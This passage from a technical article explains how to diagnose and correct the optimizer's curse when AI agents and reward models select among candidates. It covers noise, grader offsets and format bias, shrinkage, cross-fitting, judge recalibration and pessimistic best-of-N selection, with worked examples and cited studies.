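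Calculating what each remedy would do for the coding agent shows how much the remedies differ.

| Remedy | Overestimate of the chosen version | Its true pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 62.5% |
| Subtract the offset | 12.5 | 62.5% |
| Compare four versions instead of sixteen | 12.3 | 57.3% |
| Average four scores for each version | 12.4 | 64.3% |
| Average an unlimited number of scores | 10.5 | 65.1% |
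| Shrink the scores, using repeat measurements | 9.5 | 62.5% |
| Remove the grader's taste for formats | 13.8 | 63.8% |
| Recalibrate the scores on gold labels | 0 | 62.5% |

Recalibration corrects the forecast, but the agent still ships the same version. Only better measurement or a better grader improves the choice of version. Comparing just four versions lowers the forecast, but the agent also ends up with a worse program.

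Even with unlimited measurement, 10.5 points of overestimation remain, one more than the fresh score left. The grader's preferences have more influence on which option wins once noise no longer affects the choice, so their contribution rises from 4.5 to 5.5 points. Similarly, repairing the grader raises the contribution of noise from 8.0 to 8.8 points. The shares in a diagnosis therefore apply only until someone changes the agent.

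### When the error is noise

Measuring a version again reduces noise directly, but when the total number of measurements is fixed, it leaves fewer for other versions. With sixteen scores, the coding agent could score sixteen versions once each or four versions four times each. Scoring four versions four times lowers the overestimate from 17.5 to 9.3 points, but it also lowers the true pass rate of the chosen version from 62.5 to 58.3 percent. It is usually better to score many versions once and then rescore only the winner. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* also recommends putting most of the checking effort into the options that look best.

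Shrinkage needs no further measurement of the winner. Smith and Winkler's own remedy for the optimizer's curse was of this kind: state a prior for the true values, describe how noisy the estimates are, and choose by the resulting posterior means. One objection among the comments is that nobody knows which prior to use. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, test a version that takes the prior from the estimates themselves:

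revised value_i = α_i × estimate_i + (1 − α_i) × average of all estimates

α_i = σ²/(σ² + se_i²)

Here se_i is the standard error of estimate i, and σ² is the variance of the true values, which the analyst gets by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the estimates. Shrinkage preserves the ranking if all the standard errors are equal, but it can change the choice if they differ.

In the example of the ten boxes of coins, the nine noisy labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Their average is 48.6 and their variance is 71.5. Each label's error is one roll of a twenty-sided die minus another, which gives a noise variance of 66.5. That leaves 5.0 for real differences between the boxes, so α is 5.0/71.5, or 0.07. The revised value of the box marked 60 is then 49.4, so the agent takes the box correctly marked 50. The margin is small, but the agent gets the right box without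 knowing that the other nine all hold 45 coins.

Shrinkage doesn't require a normal prior. *SAGE* (2026), which improves prompts and checks them in A/B tests that show different versions to different users, uses Tweedie's formula:

expected true value = y + s² × (slope of log f at y)

where y is the estimate, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and f is the density of all the estimates. Among high estimates, still higher ones are rarer, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the winner. For the coding agent the slope at the winner's score is −25/200 and s² is 64, so the correction is −8.0 points, exactly the part that came from noise. In the tests that *SAGE* corrects, the noise was larger than the spread of true effects, so shrinkage removed more than half of a winner's lead over the average.

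All these formulas depend on a good estimate of σ², which is hard to get from only a few options. Berman and colleagues also warn that shrinkage can undervalue an option that is truly far better than the rest. The normal version can make the opposite error when a few options are extremely bad. In experiments by Hu and Tang, it shrank the winner's lead too little when the effects had heavy tails.

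A second estimate avoids these assumptions, provided its errors differ from the first one's, as in double Q-learning. One way to get a second estimate is to split the existing data, as cross-validation does. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) explain in *Optimizer's Information Criterion* that cross-validation with a few large batches tends to be pessimistic, because it evaluates decisions made with only part of the data. Leaving out one observation at a time largely avoids this bias, but requires solving the whole problem once per observation.

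Their own method calculates the expected bias from a formula and subtracts it. In a test with 40 assets and 100 observations, they used it to decide how cautious a portfolio should be. The uncorrected average overstated the portfolios' performance and five-fold cross-validation understated it, while the corrected curve had its best point at the right level of caution. The formula requires an explicit account of the costs and of how the data determine the decision, which nobody has for an agent that rewrites its own code.

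### The best correction depends on the goal

A manager who has just run an experiment may want to know how well the winning treatment will do, how its estimate compares with the best treatment available, or simply which treatment to use. Berman and colleagues show that the three errors are linked:

(estimate − value of chosen option) − (estimate − value of best option) = value of best option − value of chosen option

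In the earlier example with true values of −1, 0 and 1, these averages are 0.54, 0.22 and 0.32. The last one is the regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. A correction applied after the choice cannot reduce it.

Cross-fitting splits the data in two, chooses a winner with each half, evaluates it on the other half and averages the results. In simulated experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 participants, with each setting repeated 20,000 times, it predicted the winner's result with the least bias of the methods compared when the treatments were equal or nearly so. When the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations or more, the uncorrected estimate was the best on almost every measure, because luck rarely decided the winner and corrections added variance.

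The uncorrected ranking worked best for choosing a treatment at every effect size. If each treatment has twenty participants and the true difference is half a standard deviation, the paper's formula gives a 6 percent chance that a manager who uses all the data picks the worse treatment. The chance rises to 13 percent if the manager chooses with half the data and keeps the rest for evaluation. Choosing with all the data is therefore better, followed by either correcting the forecast or testing the winner on new participants.

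Another simulation copied conditions on a commercial testing platform, where 82 percent of the variations had no effect. When there were few variations, cross-fitting had the least bias and shrinkage had the smallest squared error, but other corrections caught up as variations were added. Choosing by the uncorrected ranking again led to the smallest losses from wrong choices.

A less biased forecast can still lead to worse decisions. Berman and colleagues point out that bias correction can widen the uncertainty so much that a company won't risk replacing its current product with a better one. Their simulated estimates were all unbiased before selection, so the comparison covers only remedies for noise. If the coding agent used cross-fitting with its usual grader, the forecast would still contain the offset and the grader's bias toward certain formats.

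### Corrections inside a self-improvement loop

Hu and Tang tested whether stricter acceptance rules would help agents that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. Their starting point was a calculation of how large a measured gain should be before the agent accepts a rewrite. If rewrites change accuracy by μ on average, with a standard deviation of s, and the measurement has independent noise with standard deviation e, the threshold is

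−μ × e²/s²

In a pilot study of one small model, later rewrites changed the true score by an average of μ = −9.4 points, with a standard deviation of s = 7.1. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of e = 8, the agent should accept a rewrite only if it measures a gain of about 12 points, or two more correct answers out of sixteen. Accepting any measured improvement is right only if rewrites don't change the true score on average.

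A rule with a pilot-based prior worked for single decisions, each with sixteen fresh items. It raised held-out accuracy by 0.28 points per decision, while accepting every measured improvement lowered it by 0.47. The rule helped mainly by accepting rewrites less often, in 8 percent of decisions instead of 44 percent. More than half of the rewrites it accepted were still harmful.

In complete runs with sixteen selection items, the advantage disappeared. The pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points below the loop that accepted every measured improvement, and a rule that chose a rewrite on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below that loop. Both differences could be due to chance. Reusing items already makes the loop slow to replace an instruction that got a lucky score, so a further threshold may block rewrites that would have helped.

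A conventional significance test did much worse on TREC, the question-sorting task. It missed 7.4 points of improvement with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. Over eight runs with each model, it accepted a total of two rewrites with the smaller model and one with the larger. None of the three was harmful, but the loop had almost stopped improving.

Priors also transferred poorly. When the pilot used another model on the same task, the rule still protected single decisions against losses and did at least as well as the significance test, but it was no better than that test when the pilot came from another task.

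Shrinking the loop's reported gains gave a more mixed result. For each generation of rewrites, Hu and Tang kept the fraction

h² = s²/(s² + e_η²)

of the winner's lead over the other candidates, where e_η is the noise specific to each candidate. The loop can estimate both terms from its own records. Over 151 runs with sixteen selection items, this left an average overstatement of only 0.7 points. Within individual settings, however, the remaining average error ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage removed too much on TREC, where the first rewrites were large real improvements, and too little on the other two tasks.

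This is because h² depends only on how the candidates differ. An error the loop has built up on its reused items shifts all the candidates' measured gains together, so it doesn't affect their spread. The typical error of a single report was still 10.7 points, almost twice as large as with the 64-item audit. With 256 selection items there was little left to correct, and shrinkage slightly increased the typical error, from 4.7 points to 5.3.

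### When the error is an offset

An offset is the easiest error to correct if the analyst has gold labels for random options, because subtracting the average difference is enough. An offset can change sign on harder problems, though, as it did for Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats a language-model judge that marks answers as right or wrong. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of right answers and rejects a share q₀ of wrong ones, and the true share of right answers is θ, then

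measured share = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

A judge that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones reports 41 percent when the truth is 30, and 76 percent when the truth is 80. Subtracting the 11 points measured on hard questions would therefore make the judge's report on easy questions worse. Solving the equation for θ corrects both:

θ = (measured share − (1 − q₀))/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

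The analyst estimates q₀ and q₁ from gold-labelled answers. When the judge is only slightly better than guessing, the denominator is close to zero, so the analyst needs many more of these answers.

This formula corrects the average over all answers, but it doesn't correct the value of the chosen ones. If a user keeps only the answers this judge accepts on the hard questions, 66 percent of them are right.

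Like a uniform uplift on project costs, a recalibration formula that rises with the score preserves the ranking, but it can still change whether to act. Suppose the coding agent's team already has a version with a known pass rate of 65 percent. The winner of sixteen candidates scores 80 on average, 75 after the team subtracts the offset, and 67 after it also shrinks the score using repeats. All three figures favour switching, but recalibrating on gold labels lowers the forecast to 62.5, so the team should keep its existing version.

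Different agents need different corrections. In all 20 combinations of model and task that *BAGEN* tested, overly optimistic budget forecasts outnumbered overly cautious ones. Within a task, weaker models' forecasts were more optimistic. A correction fitted to a strong model would therefore leave a weaker model's forecasts too optimistic.

### When the same options come out too high again

If the systematic error is option-specific, the team has to find out what the overrated options have in common. Suppose the coding agent's grader adds six points to programs in one format and subtracts six from the rest. With 50 gold-labelled programs of each kind, the analyst could measure the 12-point difference with a standard error of 1.6 points. A random sample of programs is sufficient because both formats are common.

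A random sample of programs will usually miss rare faults. The analyst should therefore use some gold labels on programs the agent chose and compare these with matched programs it did not choose.

After changing the grader, the team needs new gold labels to test the repair. The old labels helped shape the new grader, so agreement with them is weak evidence that the repair worked. The new test should again use programs the agent has chosen, since the agent will now favour whatever the repaired grader still overrates.

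If nobody can identify the feature, gold labels can still calibrate the forecast, as the straight line did for the coding agent. But the agent will go on choosing some versions for the wrong reason. If the team can get gold labels for the few highest-scoring versions, it can improve the choice by using those labels to pick among them. Unless the gold labels are exact, the team then needs to measure the winner again for its forecast.

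### When the agent leaves familiar ground

An agent that cannot collect new data can choose pessimistically, by ranking options according to

estimate − penalty for uncertainty

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes applying a penalty as the standard approach to learning from recorded experience. The penalty is small for actions common in the record and large for rare ones.

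This rule limits the agent's loss as long as every penalized estimate is at or below the option's true value. The chosen option is then worth at least its own penalized estimate, which is at least as high as the penalized estimate of the best option. The agent therefore loses at most the amount by which the best option's penalized estimate falls below its true value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) concludes that the record has to cover a good option well but doesn't have to cover all the bad ones.

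For example, an agent estimates plan A at 70, give or take 5, and plan B at 80, give or take 25. The penalized values are 65 and 55, so it chooses A. If A is really worth 70 and B is worth 78, the agent has given up 8 points to guard against B being worth only 55. Pessimistic values also make poor forecasts. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), a method that lowers its value estimates can make them very inaccurate while still guaranteeing a good choice. A team that wants good choices and accurate forecasts should choose with the pessimistic values and forecast with calibrated ones.

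*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism to best-of-N and derives a limit on what any selection method can achieve. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 over a language model's ordinary answers could still be off by 0.5 on an answer that the language model gives one time in a hundred. If the best answer is that rare, any selection method will lose at least 0.125 under some combinations of true values and reward-model errors. More computing power cannot remove this loss, because the scores don't contain the missing information.

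Their selection rule favours high-scoring answers but limits how far the choice departs from the language model's usual probabilities. They prove that beyond a certain point more answers do no further harm, and in their experiments accuracy stopped falling as N grew. Block also worked on a later paper, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), which criticizes the rule as too conservative. The paper argues that the rule penalizes all unusual answers alike, including good ones, and seldom beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

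They instead give each answer its own penalty. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. Its error is large for unusual answers, so the error can serve as the penalty. Training the network requires ordinary answers but no gold labels. They trained it on school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and then had a small Llama model generate up to 512 answers per problem. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answer at N = 512, with the highest accuracy at any N in brackets.

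| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, familiar | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BigBench-Hard, other reasoning tasks | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on familiar problems. On unfamiliar ones, the agent did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most ordinary answer. This result shows where the reward model needs replacing, because a penalty only limits the damage when the reward model makes choices worse. Some of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In the paper's example, the answer with the highest reward was wrong and ignored the required format, while the answer preferred under the penalty was right and followed it.

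Using a penalty mattered more than how strong it was. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2 percent with no penalty, 76.0 percent at a weight of 0.4, and between 79.8 and 81.0 percent at weights from 0.6 to 1. A team that chooses the weight by trying several on labelled problems should confirm the result on different ones.

Pessimism works only if the penalty is large where the errors are. The formats the coding agent favours are common among ordinary programs, so a penalty for unusual programs would not correct the errors on those formats, nor would it remove the offset. Both problems would remain even if the agent wrote only ordinary programs.

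Collecting new data is the only remedy that can show whether an unfamiliar option is good. It also takes the longest, so a team might begin with a penalty and reduce it as gold labels accumulate.

### Which test to run first

Getting a fresh score is usually the easiest first test because it needs no gold labels. If the winner's score drops sharply, the agent has a noise problem, though it may have other problems too. If the score stays the same, the team can stop repeating measurements. The test takes more work when the scorer is a trained reward model, because a fresh score then requires training a second model on new data.

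Next, the analyst needs gold labels for one random option and one chosen option from each decision. For the coding agent, 100 decisions would take 200 gold labels and 100 fresh scores. If the gold labels are exact, the offset and the contribution of noise would each have a standard error of about one point. The estimate of 4.5 points for option-specific systematic error would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, because it comes from subtracting the offset from the fresh score's overestimate. With 25 decisions, this standard error would double, and the analyst could hardly tell 4.5 points from zero.

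Measuring the full curve over different numbers of options takes more gold labels, so it can wait until the team wants to know how many options to compare. Testing on a changed distribution comes last because the analyst needs the figures for familiar cases as a baseline, unless the agent is about to work on new kinds of cases.

The results will often show both kinds of error. If a fresh score removes half of the overestimate, for example, the team should address both the noise and the grader's systematic error. It can first correct the forecast with the gold labels it already has, then work on whichever error most harms the agent's choices. An error's share of the overestimate is only a rough guide to that harm. The offset accounts for more of the coding agent's overestimate than the grader's format bias does, but removing the offset would not change which version the agent chooses.

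If random options show no offset but a fresh score of the winner is still too high, the most obvious explanation is option-specific systematic error. The same pattern appears if the fresh score reuses some of the original tasks, because part of the luck then recurs. Checking for overlap takes much less work than rebuilding a grader.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If a team attributes all 17.5 points of the coding agent's overestimate to noise, it will run more tests, and the overestimate will settle at 10.5 points. If it instead blames the grader's bias toward certain formats and removes that bias completely, 13.8 points will remain.

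Attributing the whole overestimate to a constant offset can make the agent too cautious. Suppose the team subtracts 17.5 points from every score. The forecasts are then right on average for the top scorer of sixteen versions, but 5.2 points too low for the top scorer of four and 12.5 points too low for a version scored alone. A single new version with a true pass rate of 65 percent will score 70 on average, or 52.5 after the correction. At that score, the agent will reject it in favour of a current version that passes 60 percent.

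Conservatism in one stage of training can also do harm in the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 14 billion parameters at three levels of conservatism, where a higher level is meant to keep the model closer to well-supported behaviour. They then trained each version further against three small reward models and measured its true accuracy on school arithmetic. Versions trained more conservatively in the first stage suffered more damage from exploiting the reward models' errors in the second. With only three levels, this order would appear by chance one time in six if conservatism had no effect. The result still counts against treating extra pessimism as a harmless precaution, and the researchers recommend calibrating conservatism instead of maximizing it.
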